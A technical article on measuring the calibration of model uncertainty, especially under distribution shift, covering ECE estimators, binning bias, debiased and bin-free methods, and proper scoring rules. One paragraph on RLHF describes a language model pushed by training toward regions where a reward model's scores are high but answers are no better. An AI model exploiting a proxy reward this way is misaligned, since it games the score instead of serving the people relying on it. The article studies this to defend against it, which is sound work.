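# Measuring the calibration of uncertainty far from the training distribution

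## What calibration is and why it does not carry over to new inputs

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities that a forecaster or model assigns to events and the frequencies with which those events happen. Meteorologists were checking the calibration of rain forecasts long before machine learning researchers began checking that of their models. Checking calibration requires recording the predicted probabilities, finding out the true outcomes, and comparing the two. A model that is calibrated on one collection of inputs may not be calibrated on another, and people often want to use a model on inputs quite unlike those it was tested on.

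### Stated probabilities and observed frequencies

Many models return a predictive distribution, which is a probability for every possible answer. An image classifier might give a photograph 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox". Its answer is "cat", and its confidence, the probability it gives that answer, is 0.7.

One photograph cannot show whether a confidence of 0.7 was appropriate. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) uses rain forecasts to explain how to judge probabilities over many predictions. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the other stated probabilities match their frequencies too. The same test for a classifier takes all the photographs it answered with confidence 0.7 and checks whether 70% of the answers were right. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) calls this argmax calibration,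 since it uses only the top answer. A stricter version requires the probabilities to match the frequencies for every class. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, for instance by misjudging how often the animals it calls cats are really foxes.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is well calibrated, as Dawid pointed out, but does not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. This forecaster lacks resolution, the separation of cases with different true frequencies.

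Rain forecasts show how much measured calibration can depend on which forecasts are checked. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) compared almost 13 million rain probabilities from three providers with records from 734 American weather stations. The National Weather Service's one-day forecasts for the cool season averaged 20.1%, and rain fell 21.8% of the time. Its three-day forecasts for the warm season averaged only 15.8%, while rain fell 21.9% of the time. Some of that shortfall may arise because the Service generally did not post chances of 10% and the study counted missing forecasts as zero. An earlier, smaller study, *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008), found that The Weather Channel overstated the chance of rain, again mostly in the warm season. Its short-range forecasts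 were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but not below 30% or above 90%.

Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must give probability one to being well calibrated in the long run. This holds for any selection of test days made from information available beforehand. For example, a coherent forecaster who names a median temperature for each following day gives that day a 50% chance of being above it, whatever happened on earlier days. If 80% of days then come out above, the forecaster has to regard this as a very unlikely coincidence. A model's belief in its own calibration is therefore no evidence that it is calibrated, and the evidence has to come from outcomes.

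### One model, two distributions, two verdicts

The formal definition carries the limit inside it. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, define a model f that predicts a yes-or-no outcome y as perfectly calibrated *with respect to a distribution D* if, for every value p,

E[ y | f(x) = p ] = p,

where the average runs over inputs x and outcomes y drawn from D. Calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and true frequency, is relative to D in the same way. (Testers usually estimate it by a binned figure called expected calibration error, or ECE.) Change D, and both the average and the verdict may change while the model stays exactly as it was.

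Calibration can fail to carry over even to new inputs from the same source as the training data. Carrell and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 10,000 pictures of cars and trucks, with many passes over the same pictures. By the end, its calibration error was near zero on those pictures, but on new pictures from the same source it was close to the model's error rate. A model that has memorized its training pictures classifies all of them correctly with confidence near 1. If it misclassifies a tenth of new pictures with the same confidence, its confidence on them exceeds its accuracy by about 0.1.

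A test on fresh pictures catches that failure. It can miss another one. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.80 on every input. Of the inputs it meets, 90% come from region A, where it is right 82% of the time, and 10% come from region B, where it is right 62% of the time. Overall it is right

0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.80

of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. No amount of extra test data from the same mixture will reveal a fault in its overall calibration, because there is none to find. The model is slightly too modest in A and far too bold in B, and the two errors cancel. Now let the mixture change.

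| Share of inputs from B | Share of answers that are right | Stated confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

A model that stated 0.82 in A and 0.62 in B would have been calibrated under all four mixtures. The model in the example fails because it gives one score to inputs with different true frequencies. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give an exact condition for the case where only the mix of inputs changes. The observed frequency at each stated score stays the same if and only if the inputs that receive that score have the same average true probability before and after the change. In the example, that average falls from 0.80 to 0.62.

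The condition also shows that a change of inputs need not worsen calibration. Dong and colleagues give an example in which the inputs move from one side of zero to the other, while the model's scores and the true probabilities are both symmetric around zero. The calibration error carries over unchanged, but the model was already miscalibrated. On both sides of zero, the true probability is 0.5 where the model predicts 0.75.

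Adjusting the model on familiar data does not fix this. A common adjustment, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that its probabilities fit a held-out sample. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that it kept ECE low on ordinary and mildly distorted test images, but that ECE rose significantly as the distortions grew. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that classify satellite images, temperature scaling on clear images barely changed one model's ECE on heavily clouded images, which went from 0.400 to 0.403.

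### What can change between the test and the use

In the two-region example, an input from B has the same chance of a right answer as before, but such inputs become more common. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. It is the easiest kind of shift for a tester to handle because old labelled data remains useful. When the distribution changes from the original mixture to B alone, each B input becomes ten times as common and A inputs no longer occur. The factors 10 and 0 are density ratios, which measure how many times as often an input occurs in the new distribution as in the training distribution. Weighting the old test results by these ratios gives the right answer for B, 0.62. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states two conditions for this step: the relation between input and label must stay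 fixed, and the old data must cover the new region. The second condition fails in a far region, meaning inputs that the training distribution would almost never produce, because there are no old results to weight.

Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) illustrates it with a filter for unsafe posts. At first, about 80% of the posts to which the filter gives a probability of 0.8 are unsafe. Then unsafe posts rise to 35% of the total. Their wording has not changed, but a borderline post is now more likely to be unsafe, so the filter's probabilities are too low. The correction multiplies the odds in each prediction by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. If the earlier share was 20%, for example, the overall odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.54, and a prediction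 of 0.80 should become 0.90.

The relation between inputs and labels may also change, which is often called concept shift. For example, a platform may rewrite its safety rules so that a post that was acceptable last month now breaks them. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions the extreme case, in which every yes-or-no probability turns into its complement. A model that was right on 90% of the answers it gave with confidence 0.9 is then right on 10% of them. The inputs may look exactly as they did before, in which case a monitor that checks only inputs cannot detect the change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this sort, and that a model has to learn them in a later phase, possibly from new labelled examples.

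A tester who has only unlabelled inputs from the new setting usually has to assume which of these changes took place. The calibration estimate depends heavily on that assumption, so the assumption deserves as much scrutiny as the estimate.

### Noise and missing knowledge

A stated probability of 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. The outcome may be unpredictable for anyone with the same information, like a fair coin toss, or it may be determined by something the model has not learned. The first kind, noise, is called aleatoric uncertainty, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) associates it with the spread in the data. The second kind, epistemic uncertainty, comes from lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. *Position* (2026) notes that researchers define epistemic uncertainty in substantially different ways, and that some doubt whether the two-way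 split is complete.

More training data may not reduce uncertainty in far regions if none of it comes from there. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a construction with only two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All training data sits at input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At input 1 the label always equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance and does not affect anything at input 0. No number of training examples from input 0 provides any information about input 1, but a single label from input 1 reveals the bit. If labels at input 1 are somewhat noisy and a small share η of training examples comes from there, the number of training examples needed to learn the bit grows in proportion to 1/η.

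The construction also shows that a model can express its uncertainty correctly and still fail a calibration test in a far region. The best probability the model can give at input 1 is 0.5, because it has no information about the bit. But the bit has a fixed value, so every label at input 1 is the same, and the observed frequency is either 0 or 1. The calibration error there is 0.5, the largest possible for a prediction of 0.5. The prediction is exactly right when averaged over the possible values of the bit, but a test observes only one of them. Failing such a test is therefore not proof of overconfidence.

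### Inputs that have no right answer

All of this assumes that a right answer exists. A blurred photograph of a cat still has a correct label, which someone with the original can supply. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case where there is no correct label to choose, in which a model whose only labels are cat and dog is shown an airplane. The model may still be confident if the airplane happens to share the features it uses to tell cats from dogs.

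Ovadia and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration on distorted images that still belonged to a known class. For images from outside the known classes, they reported only the model's confidence, because none of the labels it could choose was correct. One can still compute a calibration error for these images by counting every answer as wrong, in which case the error equals the average confidence. But this penalizes the model for missing a correct answer it had no way to give, and mixing such images into an ordinary calibration test makes the result hard to interpret. Whether a model flags foreign inputs should be tested separately.

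The border is not always sharp. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) observes that a change in the inputs can make the task ill-posed even when the list of classes stays the same, so a right answer may be a coincidence. For example, a satellite image completely covered by cloud still has a true land-cover label, but the image contains no evidence of it. A model could stay calibrated on such images by using how common each kind of land is as its probabilities, but many users would rather it declined to answer. The tester has to decide which behaviour counts as success before looking at the results.

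### Relying on uncertainty during a search

These distinctions matter most when a system both searches for high scores and relies on its own uncertainty estimates to stay safe. The score is usually a proxy, learned or measured, that is optimized in place of the quantity actually wanted. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, the proxy is a reward model fitted to people's preferences between answers. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes how training against this proxy can push the language model into unfamiliar regions, where scores are high but the answers are no better. A natural safeguard is to subtract a penalty wherever the reward model is uncertain. The paper notes that the penalty helps only if the stated uncertainty tracks the true epistemic uncertainty. It has to do so in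 the regions the search reaches. If the proxy overrates region B, a search for high scores will tend to move from the 90–10 mixture toward B, where the perfect calibration measured on the mixture offers no protection.

Anyone testing such a system, or a simpler one, does best to choose the metric first, because a model can score well on one metric and badly on another, as does the forecaster who always gives the average chance of rain. The next step is to collect outcomes from the region of interest, which is often the hard part. In the two-region example, few are needed. With 100 labelled inputs from B, the observed share of right answers would have a standard error of about 0.05, small enough to reveal a gap of 0.18. A sample of 1,000 from the original mixture also contains about 100 inputs from B, but they help only if the tester analyses them separately. If B made up one input in 10,000,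 a sample of that size would most likely contain none, and the tester would have to go and collect them. The final claim should cover only the kind of inputs tested, so labels from the mixture support "calibrated on this mixture" but no claim yet about B.

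## Estimating calibration error with bins, and without them

A weather service that issues only multiples of 10% uses each probability many times, so the observed frequency for each one is easy to compute. A neural network may give a confidence of 0.7314 only once in a test set of thousands. An estimator of calibration error therefore has to combine the outcomes of predictions with similar confidences. The method of combining them can change the estimate by more than the model's true calibration error.

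### Computing ECE

The usual estimator, ECE, divides the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals called bins. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, give the formula

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | acc(b) − conf(b) |,

where N is the number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, acc(b) is the share of those that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 labelled questions and its confidences fall into three bins.

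| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.040 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.067, which doesn't show that the model is underconfident in the middle bin and overconfident in the other two. A reliability diagram shows the direction of the error in each bin. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes a version with one bar per bin, whose height is the observed frequency, and a line marking the distance to the average prediction.

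The formula leaves several choices open, starting with the number of bins. If all 100 predictions go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.817 and the share of right answers is 0.78. The ECE falls to 0.037 because the underconfident answers offset some of the overconfident ones. Using more bins reduces this offsetting but leaves fewer labels in each bin.

The tester also has to choose where to put the bin edges. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) describes 15 bins of equal width as the most popular setting. Neural networks tend to be very confident, so most predictions land in the top one or two of these bins, and the others contribute little to the estimate. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions. Nixon and colleagues ranked several ways of adjusting a model's probabilities, varying the number of bins from 10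 to 50, and checked how well the rankings agreed. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.59 with equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins.

ECE averages the absolute gaps (the L1 norm). The L2 version squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. In the table this makes almost no difference (0.068 against 0.067), because the gaps are similar in size. If a model has no gap on 90% of its predictions and a gap of 0.5 on the rest, the L1 figure is 0.05 and the L2 figure is 0.16. L1 is easier to interpret, while L2 gives more weight to rare, severe errors. Published figures are often not labeled as L1 or L2.

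ECE normally covers only the top answer. To check every class, the tester computes the gaps for each one separately and averages them. Nixon and colleagues compared the two measures on the ImageNet image collection using histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin. Ordinary ECE was 0.067 before any adjustment, 0.015 after binning with all classes pooled, and 0.083 after binning each class separately. The class-by-class measure was 0.224, 0.181 and 0.156 for the same three cases. Binning each class separately therefore gave the best result of the three on the class-by-class measure, even though it was worse than no adjustment on ordinary ECE.

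With 1,000 classes, nearly all the probabilities are tiny, and they can dominate an average taken over every class. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01. Someone who will act only on the model's answer can use the top-answer version, but a doctor who weighs several possible diagnoses needs the other probabilities checked too.

### Why a perfectly calibrated model scores above zero

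Consider a model whose confidences all lie near 0.75 and whose answers are right 75% of the time at each of them. Its true calibration error is zero. A tester collects 300 labels and uses 15 equal-mass bins, so each bin holds 20 labels. The share of right answers in a bin varies by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.097.

ECE takes absolute values, so a bin with 17 right answers and a bin with 13 both add to the total, even though they err in opposite directions. For roughly normal errors, the average absolute error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard error, which gives 0.077 here. Every bin has this expected gap, and ECE averages the gaps, so the expected ECE of this perfect model is about 0.08. With 10,000 labels, each bin holds about 667, the standard error is 0.017, and the expected ECE is about 0.013.

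More generally, if the confidences lie near p and N labels fill B bins equally, a perfectly calibrated model has

expected ECE ≈ 0.80 × √( p(1 − p) × B / N ).

For p = 0.75 this gives the following values.

| Labels | 5 bins | 15 bins | 30 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.019 |

Halving the figure requires four times as many labels or a quarter as many bins. The figure also depends on the confidences, because outcomes vary less when an answer is nearly certain. If all the confidences were near 0.99, the model would have an estimated calibration error of about 0.016 with 300 labels and 15 bins.

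Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, derive the exact expected value of the binned estimate of squared calibration error for a calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With K equal-width bins and N labels, it is K/(6N) times a factor very close to 1 unless there are hardly any labels per bin. For 15 bins and 300 labels, this is about 0.0083, and its square root is about 0.09.

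The bias shrinks as the real error grows, so a tester cannot remove it by subtracting a constant. If the model with confidences near 0.75 is right only 65% of the time, its true calibration error is 0.10. With 300 labels and 15 bins, its expected ECE is about 0.12, which is 0.02 too high, compared with 0.08 too high for the perfectly calibrated model. The bias is smaller because real gaps of this size usually outweigh the chance errors, so fewer bins have a gap of the wrong sign.

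Roelofs and colleagues found the same pattern in realistic conditions. They took the outputs of ten image classifiers and fitted one curve to the distribution of each model's confidences and another to its accuracy at each confidence. They treated these curves as the truth, so each model's calibration error was known. They then drew 1,000 synthetic test sets from each model and measured bias as the difference between the average estimate and the known value. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Equal-mass bins consistently had less bias than equal-width bins, especially for models with very high confidences.

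The model with all its confidences near 0.75 seems to contradict this, because fifteen equal-width bins would put all 300 predictions into one bin and lower its expected ECE to 0.02. But with a single bin, the tester can't tell if the model is overconfident at 0.74 and underconfident at 0.76.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a model answers half its questions with confidence 0.45 and gets 5% of them right, and answers the other half with confidence 0.55 and gets 95% right. Each confidence is off by 0.40. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) uses this example with three equal-width bins. Both confidences fall into the middle bin, where the average confidence and the share of right answers are both 0.50, so the ECE is zero even with unlimited labels. Ten equal-width bins would separate the two groups and give an ECE of 0.40.

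With unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it, because gaps of opposite sign within a bin offset each other. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved this in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. They also showed that for any fixed set of bins and any model with continuous outputs (under mild conditions), there is a data distribution on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In their construction, the model's outputs are too high on half of each bin and too low on the other half.

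They also tested an ImageNet classifier after adjusting its confidences with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to held-out data. On 25,000 labelled images, 15 bins gave an L2 calibration error of about 0.02, and finer bins gave at least twice that. They concluded that earlier studies had understated the calibration errors of such models. Sampling noise also raises the plain binned estimate as the bins get finer, so anyone repeating this comparison should compare each value with the score of a perfectly calibrated model using the same number of bins.

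ECE on a finite sample can therefore overestimate the true calibration error because of noise, or underestimate it because of cancellation. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) point out in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* that ECE's expected value is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error.

### What can be proved about the number of bins

Futami and Fujisawa also derived a bound on the two effects together. With B equal-width bins and N labels, the expected distance between ECE and the true calibration error is at most

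(1 + L)/B + √( 2B ln 2 / N ).

The term (1 + L)/B bounds the error from cancellation, where B is the number of bins and L limits how steeply the true frequency can change as the stated probability changes. This term shrinks with more bins, while the square-root term, which bounds the error from noise, grows. The value of B that minimizes the bound is proportional to the cube root of N, the number of labels, and the minimized bound is proportional to 1 over that cube root. With eight times as many labels, the best number of bins therefore doubles and the bound halves.

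For a perfectly calibrated model, the true frequency rises exactly as fast as the stated probability, so L is 1. Putting L = 1 into the formula gives a best B of about 15 for 300 labels and 49 for 10,000. The corresponding bounds are 0.40 and 0.12, which are too loose to certify a model. The theorem shows how the number of bins should grow with the number of labels, but not that 15 is right for any particular test.

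It also depends on L, which the tester does not know. Chatterjee and Barber state that without such an assumption, if a model's outputs fill some interval around a value c, then for every estimator there is a data distribution on which its average differs from the true squared calibration error by at least c(1 − c)/2. At c = 0.5 that is 0.125, however many labels there are, because the true frequency might jump up and down between the confidences in the sample, and no finite sample can rule this out.

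*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for tests of whether a model is calibrated. For a small binned error of size ε, the signal-to-noise ratio is about nε²/√(2B), where n is the number of labels and B is the number of bins. Once the bins are narrow enough to show the error, quadrupling their number halves the ratio.

Roelofs and colleagues use the data to choose the number of bins. Their method, the monotone sweep, starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more until a more confident bin is less accurate than a less confident one. It then uses the last number of bins before that reversal. The method assumes that accuracy truly rises with confidence, so any reversal must be noise. In the simulations of realistic models, its average absolute bias was about 30% lower than that of the debiased estimator described below, but the debiased estimator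 did better for perfectly calibrated models.

### Debiased estimates and neighbouring predictions

The debiased estimator keeps the bins and subtracts the expected contribution of noise from each squared gap. Meteorologists introduced it, and Kumar and colleagues analysed it for machine learning. Each bin contributes

(conf − acc)² − acc(1 − acc)/(n_b − 1),

weighted by its share of the predictions. Take a bin with 20 labels and an average confidence of 0.75. If 17 answers are right, the squared gap is 0.0100, the correction is 0.0067, and 0.0033 remains. If 16 are right, the result is −0.0059. Negative values have to stay in the sum, because they balance the bins in which chance made the gap too large. Only the total should be cut off at zero.

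Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of labels needed to estimate the squared error to within half its value is roughly proportional to the number of bins, B, for the plain estimator, but to √B for the debiased one. The proof assumes that every bin receives a fair share of the predictions. The correction removes noise but not the cancellation of errors inside a bin.

No exact correction exists for the L1 version. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that always predicts 0.5, whose calibration error is |θ − 0.5|, where θ is the true frequency. The expected value of any estimate computed from n yes-or-no labels is a polynomial in θ. No polynomial has a sharp corner like the one |θ − 0.5| has at 0.5, so no estimator can be right on average for every θ. The squared error (θ − 0.5)² is a polynomial, so it does not have this problem. Kumar and colleagues offer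 an approximate correction for L1, which simulates new shares of right answers around the observed ones, measures how much the extra noise raises ECE, and subtracts that amount. It worked well in their tests, but they did not prove a guarantee.

Chatterjee and Barber avoid choosing bins by comparing neighbours. Their statistic, rankECE, sorts the predictions by stated probability p and averages the products

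(yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

over adjacent pairs, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Two neighbours have almost the same true gap but independent chance errors. In the average product the chance errors cancel out, and roughly the squared gap remains. The expected value never exceeds the true squared calibration error. It falls short by at most (V + 1)/N, where V is the total amount by which the gap moves up and down across the probability scale.

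In one of their examples, the gap has size 0.2 everywhere but switches sign back and forth 25 times across the scale, so the true squared error is 0.04. An estimate with ten bins is at most 0.016, even with unlimited data, while the expected rankECE with 10,000 labels is between 0.038 and 0.040.

The statistic also gives a test of perfect calibration, since its distribution for a calibrated model is approximately normal with a known spread. For 300 labels with probabilities near 0.75, rankECE must exceed about 0.018 to be significant at the 5% level, which corresponds to a gap of 0.13 between confidence and accuracy at every probability. A test for average overconfidence alone can detect a much smaller gap, because the difference between average confidence and accuracy on 300 labels has a standard error of about 0.025. The rank test needs larger gaps because it tests for errors of any shape.

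### Smoothing and running totals

Smooth ECE uses smoothing instead of bins. It places each residual (the outcome minus the prediction) at the predicted value, smooths the residuals with a bell-shaped curve, and adds up the absolute value of the result. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that users don't have to choose the curve's width, because the method sets it equal to the smooth ECE itself, which a short numerical search can find. Bootstrapping estimates the uncertainty in the smooth ECE estimate by recomputing it on random resamples of the data.

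In the example with confidences of 0.45 and 0.55, smooth ECE is about 0.12, while the true calibration error is 0.40. Smooth ECE is lower because it tracks how far a model is from a calibrated one, and moving every confidence by 0.05, to 0.50, would make this model perfectly calibrated. Smooth ECE therefore suits someone who considers such a model nearly calibrated, but it is not a substitute for the average gap at the stated confidences.

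Other methods smooth the outcomes to estimate the true frequency at each confidence. A kernel estimator does this for each case by averaging the outcomes of the other cases, with more weight on those with similar confidence. It can handle many classes at once, but it requires a bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights fall off, and it assumes that the true frequency changes little within that distance. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, one kernel estimator had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models and by far the most for realistic ones. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) studies a version that adds random noise of width σ to the model's raw scores. With n labels, its sampling error is of order 1/√(nσ), so halving σ requires twice as many labels for the same precision.

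Cumulative statistics use neither bins nor a bandwidth. The tester sorts the predictions by confidence and keeps a running total of outcome minus confidence, divided by N. The statistic is this total's largest distance from zero. Roelofs and colleagues mention such a measure, modelled on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two cumulative distributions. In the 0.45 and 0.55 example, the total falls to −0.20 after the less confident half and then returns to zero, so the statistic is 0.20. The statistic works best when a model is overconfident over one long stretch of the scale. If the gap keeps changing sign, the running total stays close to zero. In Chatterjee and Barber's example with 25 oscillations, the statistic would reach only 0.004, although the gap is 0.2 everywhere.

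### Estimating on held-out labels

Berta and colleagues' estimator, V-ECE, treats estimating calibration error as a prediction problem. It divides the labelled data into five parts and uses four to train a recalibrator, a model that predicts the true frequency from the stated probability. On the fifth, it uses only the direction of the recalibrator's correction. If the recalibrator raises the stated probability, V-ECE records the outcome minus the stated probability, and if the recalibrator lowers it, the stated probability minus the outcome. V-ECE repeats this until each part has been held out once, then averages the recorded differences to get the estimate.

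If the direction is right, the average difference at a given probability equals the size of the gap. If it is wrong, the average difference equals minus that size. A poor recalibrator can therefore only lower the expected estimate, so V-ECE is on average a lower bound on the true calibration error. This argument requires that the labels are independent draws from one distribution and that the recalibrator never trains on the labels used to evaluate it, but it does not require smoothness or a rising accuracy curve. Replacing negative totals with zero can break the bound slightly, by at most an amount on the order of the sampling noise.

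To compare estimators on realistic models with a known true calibration error, Berta and colleagues fitted a separate model to the real outcomes of 176 yes-or-no classifiers, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them. For L1 error, V-ECE's median estimate was 84% of the true value. Most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same labels overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the held-out versions.

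Bins are still competitive for L1 error on yes-or-no predictions, where ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE. V-ECE had a clearer advantage with many classes, where it was the most accurate of five methods. The benchmark's smallest test set had about 900 labels, so it doesn't show how well V-ECE works with 200 or 300.

### What gets worse under shift

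Labels from an unfamiliar region are usually scarce. Suppose a tester has 10,000 labels from familiar data and 300 from the new region, and the model is perfectly calibrated on both, with confidences near 0.75. With 15 equal-mass bins, its expected ECE rises from 0.013 on the familiar data to 0.08 on the new region, a sixfold increase caused entirely by the smaller sample. To account for this, the tester can draw many random samples of 300 from the familiar labels, compute the ECE of each, and compare the new region's ECE with the range of those values.

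Small calibration errors may remain undetectable. In a simulation by Roelofs and colleagues, reliably detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 labels, even with the monotone sweep. With fewer than 500 labels, only errors above 10 points could be detected reliably.

A change in the model's confidences can also alter the estimate, even if the number of labels stays the same. Suppose a calibrated model gives confidences near 0.99 on 300 familiar inputs. With fifteen equal-width bins, they all fall in one bin, and the expected ECE is about 0.005. On 300 shifted inputs, the model is still calibrated, but its confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The predictions now occupy eight bins and their outcomes vary more, so the expected ECE is about 0.05. If equal-mass bins use edges taken from the familiar data, shifted inputs with lower confidences may crowd into the lowest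 bin, where overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. Drawing new edges for the shifted data fixes the crowding, but the two ECE values then use different bins, so the tester should report both sets of edges.

When labels are scarce, testers may be tempted to use wide bins, which make errors more likely to cancel. Suppose half the shifted images are blurred and half are dark. The model gives confidence 0.70 on the blurred images and is right 50% of the time, and gives 0.78 on the dark images and is right 98% of the time. With five equal-width bins, both groups fall between 0.6 and 0.8. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.74, so the binned error is zero, while the true calibration error is 0.20. Finer bins would separate these groups. But if both groups had the same confidence, as in the earlier two-region example, neither finer bins nor the bin-free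 estimators would help, because they all group cases by stated probability. The errors would then show up only in separate estimates for each kind of input.

The assumption that accuracy should rise with confidence is also harder to defend on shifted data. Roelofs and colleagues explicitly set aside differences between the training and test distributions when they argued for it. Under shift, a model may be most confident on the inputs it gets wrong. The monotone sweep would then treat a real fall in accuracy at higher confidence as noise and stop at a small number of bins, which could hide the fall.

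V-ECE's lower bound still holds if the labels are independent draws from the new region. But with few labels, the recalibrator may often get the direction of the error wrong, so a value near zero is weak evidence of calibration. The tester can instead fix the direction in advance. If there is reason to expect overconfidence, the average confidence minus the accuracy is a lower bound on the calibration error, apart from sampling noise, and can be computed without bins or a fitted model. With 300 labels, an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.70, the difference is 0.15 with a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.20, so the calibration error in the region is probably at least 0.10.

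### What to report

A reader can interpret a calibration estimate only if the tester gives the estimator, the norm, the probabilities it covers (top answer or every class), the number of labels, and the number and type of bins. The report should also include the score that a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same test. The tester can find it by simulation:

1. Keep the model's confidences on the test inputs exactly as they are.
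2. For each input, draw an artificial outcome that is "right" with probability equal to the confidence.
3. Compute the same estimator, with the same rule for placing the bins.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and record the average and the 95th percentile.

If a model with confidences near 0.75 is perfectly calibrated, its ECE estimated from 300 labels in 15 equal-mass bins averages about 0.08, with a 95th percentile of about 0.10. An observed ECE of 0.09 is therefore compatible with perfect calibration. An ECE of 0.11 is evidence of miscalibration, though the true error could be well below 0.11.

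The estimate should also come with a confidence interval. Bootstrapping the plain ECE is unreliable because ECE is never negative and each resample adds its own noise, so the whole interval can lie above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. Bootstrapping the debiased estimator is safer. If the labels come in groups, such as frames from the same video or scans of the same patient, the tester should resample whole groups, since 300 frames from one video carry much less information than 300 unrelated images. The simulation of a perfect model also assumes independent outcomes, so it will give too low a score for grouped labels.

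A single bin count is rarely enough. With 300 labels, reporting results for 5, 10 and 15 equal-mass bins, each next to its simulated score, shows whether the conclusion depends on the binning. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026), a study of a new training method, reports ECE under several binning choices in an appendix. Its main results use the Brier score and log loss, which need no bins and also reflect how well the model separates likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

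## Why accuracy and calibration error are not enough: proper scoring rules

Accuracy leaves out the probabilities a model states, and calibration error does not measure how well those probabilities separate likely successes from likely failures. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score and log loss, score each prediction against its outcome, and the average score reflects both calibration and this separation, which is called resolution.

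### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let p be the stated probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common scores are penalties, so lower is better:

Brier score = (p − y)²

logarithmic score (log loss) = −log p if the event happens, −log(1 − p) if it does not.

The tester averages the score over all test cases. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the event has probability q can expect no better score than by stating q. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. For the Brier score, one line of algebra shows why the truth is optimal:

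q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it is zero only when p = q. The expected logarithmic score has slope (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), so it falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards.

Some natural-looking scores fail this test. Under the absolute error |p − y|, a forecaster who believes 0.6 and states 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48, but stating 1 lowers it to 0.40. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) classifies accuracy as proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters can't improve their expected accuracy by misstating their beliefs, but they can exaggerate without penalty, because confidences of 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same credit for the same answer.

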